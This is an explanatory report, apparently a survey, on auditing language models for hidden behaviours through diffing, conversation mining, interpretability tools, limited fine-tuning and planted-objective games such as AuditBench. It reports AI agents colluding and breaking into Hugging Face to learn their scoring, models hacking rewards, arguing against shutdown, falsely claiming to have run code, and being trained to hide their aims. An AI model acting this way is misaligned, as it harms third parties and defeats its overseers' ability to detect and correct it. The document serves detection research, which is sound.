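Pope and colleagues first tested the program on differences they had created. They instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a narcissist or someone interested in maths, and gave another copy no persona. They tested each of 36 personas four times, using prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one accepted description identified the persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description.

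This was a fairly easy test, because an instruction to play a character can affect nearly every answer. The program did much worse when the character rarely showed in the answers. Only 10% of the prompt groups led to a correct description of a character opposed to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model tended to avoid expressing such views.

They then studied three real modifications. In the first, the developers had trained a Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In the second, Pope and colleagues edited the weights of another Llama model to replace ten individual facts. In the third, other researchers had trained a Llama model to forget Harry Potter. The table shows the average number of descriptions that passed the test over three runs, for each of three sets of prompts: statements about personality and values, questions that invite common misconceptions, and unfinished sentences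 from Wikipedia.

| Modification | Personality statements (of 135) | Misconceptions (of 15) | Unfinished sentences (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 12.7 | 25.3 |
| Replacing ten facts | 41 | 12.7 | 37.3 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 0.7 | 10 |

The edited model gave the best example of a result nobody would have thought to test for. One of its ten edits changed the answer to a question about where somebody died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then tended to bring up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when asked about other things, and described entertainers as political figures. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test that recorded only whether the model agreed with each personality statement showed almost no change.

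The zero for the Harry Potter model suggests that the program doesn't simply report differences that aren't there. But this model did have side effects. When it had to finish sentences about real people, it left blanks, gave vague answers or got people's roles wrong. A tester who used only the personality statements would have missed these side effects.

The number of accepted descriptions also depends on which language model scores them. For the edited model, the average across the three sets of prompts was 29.3 with a Qwen model, 16.7 with GPT-5 nano and 14.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so the counts are a rough guide to how much a modification changed.

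The program is poorly suited to rare behaviours. If the modified version does something alarming in one answer out of 1,000, a set of 20 answers has about a 2% chance of including it. Even if the language model noticed and described the behaviour, the description would almost certainly fail the test, because the scoring step uses at most 200 new answers from the modified version, and these would usually contain no further example. A person reading the same answer might have investigated further, so strict control of false positives can discard a real finding when one bad answer is enough to matter.

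### Differences that never reach the answers

Similar comparisons work on commercial models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave 1,000 prompts from real users to two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. Neither change is dangerous, but an outsider could find both without access to the model's weights or training data.

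They also tried two methods of comparison on models with planted behaviours. One model was a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice to make it broadly misaligned. Both methods detected its harmful advice, although one description of that advice applied to only 3.4% of prompts. The other was a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume the user was a woman. Both methods missed this assumption and detected only that the model's answers had become shorter and worse, a side effect of the fine-tuning.

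Kempf and colleagues looked into the failure and found that the Gemma model had never stated its assumption in response to their prompts, few of which gave it any reason to. More careful analysis of the same answers would not have helped. A tester would need different prompts or a way to compare the models' internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends such a comparison as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", but not as an infallible method.

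### Conversations that go badly

Developers of popular assistants have a much larger source of prompts, because people use their products for things that no tester would think of. They can't read every conversation, so they need a way to choose which ones to read. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI looks for users whose mood gets worse.

Judge models read past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow this, without being given a list of specific faults to find. They look for signs that the user has become frustrated, upset or discouraged, and assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain it. They then group the problems they find into common themes.

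Some of the problems were easy to see from users' complaints. In one case, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and report back, which it couldn't do, and kept the user waiting for hours. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all of their data. A tester who read the code without the user's reply might not have realised that it was wrong.

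Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They are therefore a better place to look than a random sample, but they could still contain only a small share of the violations. As an invented example, suppose the mood worsens in 500 of 10,000 conversations, and 2% of those and 1% of the rest contain a violation. The 500 conversations would contain 10 violations, and the other 9,500 would contain 95.

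As a check, Sheahan reports that the judges' findings reproduced known differences between ChatGPT models, such as complaints that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. OpenAI also tested the judges on conversations that human experts had labelled. As a judge, GPT-5 was better than the older o3 and o1 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and at rating how severe the problems were. Problems were more common in the test set than in ordinary use, so a judge would probably raise more false alarms for each real problem in practice.

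### Harms that users enjoy or don't notice

The mood signal is weakest when a harmful answer makes the user happy. Someone who asks whether their business plan is brilliant may be delighted to hear that it is, and a user with a delusion may be comforted when the model agrees. If developers look only at conversations that leave the user unhappy, they could miss almost all flattery.

Users also can't react to mistakes they haven't noticed. A person who gets wrong advice about a tax deadline may thank the assistant and discover the mistake months later. Sheahan reports that the judges identified some problems users seemed not to notice, but something in the conversation still had to draw the judges' attention to each problem.

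The person harmed may not be in the conversation. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT helped a user write messages asking someone for a gift card, which looked like a possible romance scam. The judge flagged the conversation because the messages described the sender as distressed, which it treated as a sign of the user's own mood. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The judge might have missed the conversation if the messages hadn't mentioned distress.

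The signal also produces false leads, since a user may become upset because of the subject of the conversation or because the assistant correctly refused to do something. The judge has to distinguish these cases from real faults. Developers could estimate how many faults the signal misses by having judges also examine a random sample of the other conversations.

Even a perfect judge would find these problems only after they had affected someone. The Excel user had already lost their data by the time there was a complaint to analyse. This is tolerable for annoying habits, which developers can fix before most users encounter them, but it is a poor way to learn about a behaviour that could cause serious harm the first time it occurs.

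### How OpenAI found the goblins

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins shows how a behaviour can be found without a formal search. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar after its release in November 2025, and the company began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit had not shown up as a sudden change in a test score.

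The increase didn't seem alarming, but it became larger with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

The cause was a reward that OpenAI used to train the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy character, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't. Some of the model's answers also became training examples, which could have reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further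 investigation found similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, and employees noticed the goblins again when they tested that model in Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

A comparison of word counts between versions would probably have flagged the rise of "goblin" without anyone suggesting the word. The mood signal might have been less useful because, as OpenAI points out, one goblin in an answer can be charming, and the habit became irritating only through repetition.

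### The Hugging Face intrusion

A far more serious behaviour came to light in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

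The agents were in an evaluation, so no customer complaints could have exposed the problem. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in its production systems and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models had done it, The Record reports in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says its security team had also discovered the unusual activity internally.

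Security staff could detect the break-in without predicting that AI agents would cooperate on one, because they monitor for unauthorised access from any source. Working out what the agents had done was much harder. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and its investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

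## Can inspecting or retraining a model expose a behaviour whose trigger is unknown?

Prompting a model, comparing two versions of it and reading its conversations can expose a behaviour only if it appears in an answer, and a behaviour with a trigger may never appear during testing. An auditor can instead examine the model's internal activity, or change the model slightly and see what it does. Both approaches have exposed planted behaviours, but inspection is unreliable, and the most promising retraining method only works for behaviours the auditor already suspects.

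### Why a trigger defeats prompting

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to have a bad habit that appears only when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) says that nobody will review the answers. One copy ignores dangers that the user mentions. In an example from its training data, someone who hasn't exercised for 12 years has entered a marathon next month and asks where to stay the night before. The model warns about injuries and heart problems if the system prompt mentions review, but recommends a hotel near the start without a warning if the prompt says that answers reach the user unfiltered.

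A tester could ask this question thousands of times under ordinary instructions and get a warning every time. More samples don't help, because the chance of seeing the behaviour is close to zero unless the prompt contains a triggering sentence. Automated searches have the same problem, since a prompt that nearly contains the trigger may score no better than any other.

Kane and colleagues tried ten standard attacks on these models. Five used prefilling, and the other five had the model continue a document as a character other than an assistant. They also trained five control models that behave well under every system prompt, and sampled 100 answers per attack from each model. A judge model found signs of the hidden habits about as often in the controls as in the flawed models.

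This was a fairly weak search. WeirdChat's programs tried far more prompts. An auditor who suspected that oversight was the trigger could have exposed all five models by adding one sentence, but auditors can't rely on guessing the trigger.

### Splitting activity into features

Even without the trigger, a model's internal activity might contain traces of a hidden behaviour. These traces are hard to read because the individual numbers that make up the activity mean little.

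A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the numbers for each token as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here h is the activity at one token and b is a constant. The patterns d₁ to dₙ are called features, and f₁ to fₙ are their strengths, which are nearly all zero for any given token. Training adjusts the dictionary to keep the sum close to h while using few features, so nobody has to specify the features in advance.

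The features also start without names. To name one, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly. If they are all recipes containing chocolate, the label might be "chocolate in recipes". The auditor can then take an odd answer and list the features that were active as the model wrote it. The auditor can also start from a worry such as deception, look for features with related labels, and check which prompts activate them.

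*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted aim. The model's training text included invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers in reinforcement learning. It was then trained to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them.

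In earlier work on the same kind of model, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text. The successful autoencoder may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoder on generic text. It had features for individual biases, including the chocolate one, but none for the idea that connected them, and it didn't reliably improve the auditors' success rate. A concept that is rare in an autoencoder's training text may never get its own feature, which is a serious weakness when searching for hidden behaviours.

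### Asking a second model about the first

Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about a different model's activity. *Activation Oracles* does this with a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. The researchers run the original model on a prompt and record its activity. They then give the copy, called the oracle, a question that contains placeholder tokens, and add the recorded activity at those positions:

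h_new = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activity at a placeholder, v is the recorded activity, and |h| and |v| are their lengths. The formula scales v to the same length as h before adding it to h. The oracle learns from about a million questions with known answers, including ones about the original model's instructions and about the words just before the recorded activity.

The researchers then tested whether an oracle could report something absent from the prompt. They used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting internals. On a task involving secret instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. However, these models were using their secrets when the researchers recorded their internal activity, and a behaviour that has not been triggered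 may leave a much weaker trace.

Oracles are also hard to trust. They don't learn to express uncertainty, so they often guess confidently. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways to reduce made-up and vague answers, but they report only marginal gains in the oracles' abilities. They also warn that an oracle may work out the original prompt from the activity and answer from that, which would reveal nothing hidden. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

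An oracle may also fail to report something that is there, so an auditor shouldn't be reassured when it finds nothing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in the activity from the oracle's ability to describe it, and reports blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles.

### Turning activity into text and back

An auditor has to know what to ask an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders to avoid this. One copy of the model writes a short description of an activity vector h. A second copy sees only the description z and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training reduces the average of

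|h − reconstruction(z)|²

so that the description contains as much as possible of what the second copy needs. Training doesn't directly reward truth or readability. The descriptions are readable because both copies first practise on ordinary summaries, and a penalty then discourages the writing from drifting too far. The reconstructions capture about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activity.

Anthropic used the method when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as though the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples. The method helped explain a trigger that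 nobody had planted, but the researchers already knew about the behaviour.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these descriptions also helped auditors discover the aim planted in Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, auditors who had the descriptions discovered it 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The descriptions mainly helped auditors connect odd behaviours, and didn't significantly increase how many they found. The result also depended on which layer the researchers looked at. Descriptions of a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

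The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims about the text against the text itself, but claims about the model's aims need independent evidence. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens to describe the activity at a single token.

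The descriptions can also suggest that a model is treating a prompt as a test, which could trigger good behaviour. Anthropic found signs of this on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using such figures only for comparisons, because the method isn't calibrated to measure how strongly the model treats a prompt as a test.

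To find an unknown trigger, an auditor needs to know how the model would behave if the prompt were different. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a simple version of this problem. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used a description of its activity to decide whether the mark had caused the error. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and changes to the method that helped on most other tests didn't help here.

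Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding that several ways of reading a model's activity, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They suggest that a model's activity on one prompt may contain little information about what it would do on another. If so, a better description of its activity on ordinary prompts won't reveal a trigger that those prompts don't contain.

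### Pushing the model without a target

A tester can also steer a model by adding a vector to its activity, then see how its answers change. Arditi and colleagues steered models into refusing, but they needed examples of harmful and harmless requests to find the right vector. Unsupervised steering vectors, which Kane and colleagues credit to Mack and Turner (2024), don't require examples of any particular behaviour.

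The method adds a vector θ at an early layer and adjusts it to change the activity at a later layer as much as possible. In a simple version, for one prompt, it maximises

Σₜ |Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)|², with |θ| = R

where Zₜ(θ) is the later activity at token t with the vector added, Zₜ(0) is the activity without it, and R fixes the vector's length. If R is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. In between, the model may write fluently but do something quite different. The tester trains many vectors, often keeping each at right angles to the others, and reads the answers they produce. Nobody needs to name a behaviour until it appears.

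Mack and Turner tried this on small Qwen models that they had trained to solve arithmetic problems normally, except that certain numbers made the model write that it loves cheese or repeat a hateful phrase. They trained 100 vectors using one ordinary problem, and some of these vectors brought out the planted behaviours. The method failed on a subtler behaviour, where certain numbers made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working. Searching for the largest change in activity probably favours conspicuous behaviours over small errors, which might matter more in code or accounts.

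Mack and Turner also trained 32 vectors on a dangerous request that a larger Qwen model refused. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as part of a game, and two others made it more willing to give real-world help. When they subtracted the last two instead of adding them, the model refused some harmless requests.

The 2024 follow-up *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes hundreds of vectors at right angles to one another with much the same effect, so the number of vectors is a poor guide to how many behaviours a model has. Braun (2026) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the effects of steering vectors in general vary between samples and are unreliable for many behaviours. Steering may also put a model in a state that no prompt would produce, so an auditor who sees a steered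 model do something alarming still has to find out whether the unmodified model ever does it.

### Measuring how easily a model learns a behaviour

Kane and colleagues introduced limited-parameter fine-tuning, in which the auditor trains the model on examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small part of the model's parameters change. A model that already shows the behaviour in some situations should need less training to show it more generally than a model that never shows it.

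The method usually trains an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. It has four steps:

1. The auditor collects examples in which an assistant openly shows the suspected behaviour. These don't need to include the trigger.
2. The auditor picks a random fraction p of the trainable weights and trains only those, usually for 100 steps.
3. Every few steps, a judge model scores the model's answers to new prompts for the behaviour.
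4. The auditor repeats this with other fractions, and with controls. A control can be a similar model without the suspected behaviour, or the same model trained on a different behaviour.

Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so Kane and colleagues divide the score by the score after the same number of steps with all the trainable weights:

Recovered Elicitability = e(p) / e(100%)

Here e is the judge's score. For example, if a model scores 48 after training 5% of the weights and 75 after training all of them, its Recovered Elicitability is 0.64.

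The fraction of weights the auditor trains has to be neither too small nor too large. If it is too small, neither the model nor its control learns the behaviour, and both score near zero. Both learn it well if the fraction is too large, so their scores are again close. As an invented example, the model and its control might score 2 and 1 when the auditor trains 0.1% of the weights, 70 and 15 at 5%, and 95 and 94 at 100%.

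One explanation for the gap in the middle is that a model with the behaviour only has to extend it to new situations, while the control has to learn it from scratch. This is plausible, but Kane and colleagues didn't test it by looking at what changed inside the models.

Recovered Elicitability can also be misleading if a model already shows the behaviour before training. A model that starts at 30 and reaches 60 after full training would have a Recovered Elicitability of 0.5 even if the limited training had no effect. Kane and colleagues mostly studied behaviours that rarely appeared at the start, so this matters less in their tests.

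### Tests on planted behaviours

Kane and colleagues first tried the method on the five Qwen3-8B models that the ten attacks had failed to expose. The models' habits were ignoring risks, agreeing with faulty reasoning, leaving tasks unfinished, arguing against shutting down AI systems, and recommending tempting options that are worse in the long run. The researchers trained each model and its control on 450 examples of the relevant habit, none of which mentioned missing oversight.

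With 5% of the weights trainable, every flawed model showed its habit more strongly than its control did. For most habits, the difference was largest with between 3% and 10% of the weights trainable. For the habit of leaving tasks unfinished, it was largest between 10% and 50%, perhaps because that habit means stopping partway through a list instead of writing a different kind of prose.

The controls make this test easier than a real audit. Kane and colleagues had trained the controls to behave well even when the system prompt said that nobody was checking, so they may have been harder to retrain than an ordinary model. An auditor is also unlikely to have a matching control. In a second test, the researchers therefore trained each flawed model on all five habits. At 5%, four of the five models recovered nearly all of their own habit but not the others. The fifth model, which left tasks unfinished,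 did not readily learn even its own habit.

The next test used seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. This time the 200 training examples showed a different behaviour related to the planted one. For a model trained to be sceptical of certain AI laws, the examples dismissed a company's internal safety checks and urged it to release powerful models quickly. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than an unmodified Qwen3-14B. The difference was clearest when 10 to 20% of the adapter was trainable.

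This is better evidence, because an auditor will rarely guess a hidden behaviour exactly. But Kane and colleagues chose these models partly because their planted behaviours were clear when compared with Qwen3-14B, so the method might do worse on the rest of the collection. It is also unclear how closely the examples need to match the behaviour.

### Tests on behaviours nobody planted

The most interesting tests involve ordinary open models. *Gemma Needs Help* found that Gemma 3 27B expresses distress after repeated failures in long conversations. Kane and colleagues trained Gemma, and two models without this habit, on 450 distressed answers to puzzles. They also trained Gemma on two behaviours it was not known to show: answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence.

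The test on Qwen3.6-35B used a behaviour that WeirdChat's search had found, falsely claiming to have run code. The search had found no prompts for the two control behaviours, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. At 5%, Recovered Elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for both controls.

The table summarises the comparisons and the fractions at which they worked best or gave a clear difference.

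| Model | Suspected behaviour | Control | Fraction trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen3-8B models | a planted habit in each | matching models without the habit | 3–10% for most |
| Seven AuditBench models | related to a planted behaviour | Qwen3-14B | 10–20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | expressing distress | Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | 15–25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | expressing distress | answering in Greek, mentioning birds | 5% |
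| Qwen3.6-35B | claiming to have run code | lashing out, recommending hard drugs | 5% |

Recovering Gemma's distress took 15 to 25% of the adapter in one experiment, but only 5% in the other. Kane and colleagues don't explain the difference. An auditor wouldn't know the right fraction in advance, so they would have to try several.

Qwen's two zeros might partly reflect resistance from safety training rather than the absence of a hidden tendency. Developers train assistants not to abuse users or recommend hard drugs, which could make both behaviours harder to learn from a small change. Dividing by the score after full training corrects for some differences in difficulty, but not necessarily this one. The Gemma results are more convincing because they compare the same behaviour across models as well as different behaviours in the same model, and the controls are harmless.

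### What an auditor could do with the result

The method's main limitation is that the auditor must already suspect the behaviour and have examples of it. In principle, auditors could test hundreds of suspicions. Kane and colleagues report that their 993 training runs on the Qwen3-8B models took an average of about 18 minutes each on one graphics processor. Testing one behaviour at eight fractions, with three runs per fraction and the same number for a control, would take 48 runs, or roughly 14 hours. Larger models would need more computing time.

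Anyone testing many suspicions would also need to know the method's error rate, because false alarms would add up. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it raises false alarms or misses real behaviours, and they didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

The method also requires access to the model's weights or to a service that allows this kind of training. Some companies let customers fine-tune commercial models without seeing the weights, and Kane and colleagues suggest that these companies could adapt their services to restrict how much of the model changes.

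A positive result doesn't reveal the trigger either. In the marathon example, the auditor would learn that the model is unusually ready to ignore risks, but not that it does so when told nobody is checking. The auditor would then have reason to run a more extensive prompt search for the trigger, varying the system prompt as well as the question. Until that search succeeded, the developer wouldn't know which users were at risk.

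## How well do audits find behaviours that were planted on purpose?

Auditors find many planted behaviours, but their success depends heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour and whether they also trained the model to hide it. In one set of tests, an AI auditor using its best tool succeeded in 87% of its attempts on one group of models, but it averaged 22% across all its tools on another group.

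Researchers can calculate these percentages only because they know which faults they planted. If they train ten models to have one known fault each, for example, and the auditor finds seven of the faults, they know it missed three. They can also measure how often the auditor raises a false alarm by including some models without a planted fault.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test in which one group of researchers planted an objective in Claude Haiku 3.5 and four other teams tried to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the same kind of model, which puts chocolate in recipes because it has learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain it.

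The model exploited the 47 reward-model flaws it had trained on and the other five described in the invented documents. The flaws had nothing in common except that, according to the documents, they earned high scores, so the model seems to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than 47 separate habits.

At first, the model readily admitted this aim. So the trainers also trained it never to give the real reason for its odd behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

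The four teams knew that something was wrong with the model, but not what. Three of them also received a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason.

The teams found plenty of odd behaviour just by chatting with the model, but its explanations were vague, such as that chocolate added depth of flavour. Other approaches came closer to revealing what had been planted. The model rated its own sycophancy (its tendency to tell people what they want to hear) at 8.5 out of 10. When an auditor prefilled an answer with what looked like private notes, the model sometimes continued them with a reminder not to mention reward models.

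The three teams with training data all found the right answer, and the team without it failed. A researcher on the fastest team found the documents about reward models in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features became active. After finding the documents, a team could read the flaws they listed or ask the model for all the information it could give on the subject.

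The autoencoder may not have been necessary. Anthropic later found that a search engine that ranks documents by meaning could find the same documents from the same sentence. The autoencoder did better when the search began with a recipe for a chocolate omelette. The search engine returned other recipes, but the autoencoder features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about flaws in reward models. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

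The condition that failed and the one that set the record each had only one team, so the game can't separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. The game was also unusually easy for anyone with the training data, because a small set of documents explained everything. By contrast, the contaminated examples behind Olmo 2's trigger were preference pairs that never described the fault they caused.

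### Repeating the game with agents

People can't repeat an audit once they know which behaviour was planted, and expert auditors are hard to recruit. In July 2025, Anthropic introduced three AI agents that can repeat an audit as often as researchers like.

One was an investigator that played the original game, with tools for chatting, searching the training data and inspecting features. It won 13% of the time and often failed because it settled on an early theory. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined the copies' findings, the win rate rose to 42%.

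If ten independent runs each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time. To combine their reports, a person or program would still have to recognise the correct one among the wrong ones.

Another agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The remaining agent held hundreds of conversations at once, looking for anything worrying. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

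The investigator's results may be too favourable because Anthropic developed it on the same game used to test it. The researchers took precautions against tailoring it to that game, but a new game would be a better test.

### A copy that was harder to question

Outsiders can't download Claude's weights, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They used the same invented documents but replaced the later stages with preference training. After they finally trained it not to confess, the model almost never revealed its aim, even when the agent questioning it already knew what the aim was.

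Two methods that worked on the original had success rates near zero on the copy. One makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, where the original hadn't learned to hide its flaws. This revealed something about them in 1.2% of the original's samples. The other has the model continue a third-person description of the assistant, which worked in 11.4% of the original's samples. A method's success on a model with planted flaws can therefore depend on exactly how developers trained that model to hide them.

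Inspecting the copy's internals was more promising. One feature was active on the documents describing the flaws and also where the model exploited a flaw, for example by recommending a film or adding pointless decimal places. But in the unmodified Llama model, this feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run a game with the copy, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have understood what the feature meant.

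### AuditBench

A single planted aim is a poor basis for comparing methods, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to see, such as flattering the user in nearly every reply. Others depend on the subject or the user. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

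All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers planted each behaviour by two methods:

- **Demonstrations.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Synthetic documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which people had observed PRISM-4 behaving this way.

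Many of the models confessed to their planted behaviours, so they then needed training not to. According to the AuditBench announcement, models trained on demonstrations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents on about 51%.

To reduce this, the researchers had an agent extract confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, and another model rewrote those answers to remove anything revealing. Half of the models learned to imitate the rewritten answers, and the other half were trained with KTO, a method that also makes the original confessions less likely. After KTO, confession rates were about 1% for behaviours planted through demonstrations and 2% for those planted through documents. Each behaviour has four versions, one for each combination of planting method and method of training against confession.

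The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The researchers told it that the model it was auditing had a planted behaviour. It could always chat with that model, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers tested 13 set-ups, with 16 runs per model in each, for a total of 11,648 runs.

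### Why helper models made the difference

The table shows average success rates for some of the set-ups. "With a helper" means that a second language model writes a varied batch of 20 or 100 prompts, runs them all on the model under test and gives the auditor the results.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
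| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods did not help when the auditor had to operate them alone. The auditor never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill answers, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway, which reveals little. A helper ensured that the model faced many different prompts, whatever the auditor tried.

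Having the model write the user's messages could reveal a trigger the auditor didn't know about. The model that praises Anthropic's researchers behaves normally in most conversations, and the auditor rarely identified its behaviour by chatting. When the helper had the model write messages as the user, some of these users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then claimed to work at various AI companies and saw that the model's responses differed. With this tool, the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on demonstrations.

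This worked because the model had learned what the users in its training conversations were like. The method needs few resources, and developers could try it on any model whose chat format they control, but it might not reveal a trigger that never appeared in the users' messages.

Tools for inspecting a model's internals were less successful overall, but they sometimes helped. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation in discussions of particular laws. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features included some about AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two of the black-box methods with a helper.

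### Documents are easier to detect than demonstrations

The auditor's success depended about as much on how a model had been trained as on which tool the auditor used. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and then on rewritten answers, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO.

One reason for the difference is that a model trained on documents has learned text that describes its own behaviour. The best tool asks the model to continue plain text, which may lead it to produce more of these descriptions. A model trained on demonstrations has seen only examples of the behaviour, so it has no description to reproduce. With a helper, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models that had imitated the rewritten answers, and in 82.6% of runs on those trained with KTO.

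On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools lowered the auditor's success rate compared with chat alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The white-box tools helped on the easiest group but, on average, lowered success on both groups trained with KTO. A company that tested an inspection method only on the easiest group could therefore buy one that makes its audits worse.

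Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group best resembles the models that companies will need to audit. But few ordinary faults are explained in 40,000 training documents, so the high rates for document-trained models are probably less relevant.

### Why a good tool may not help an auditor

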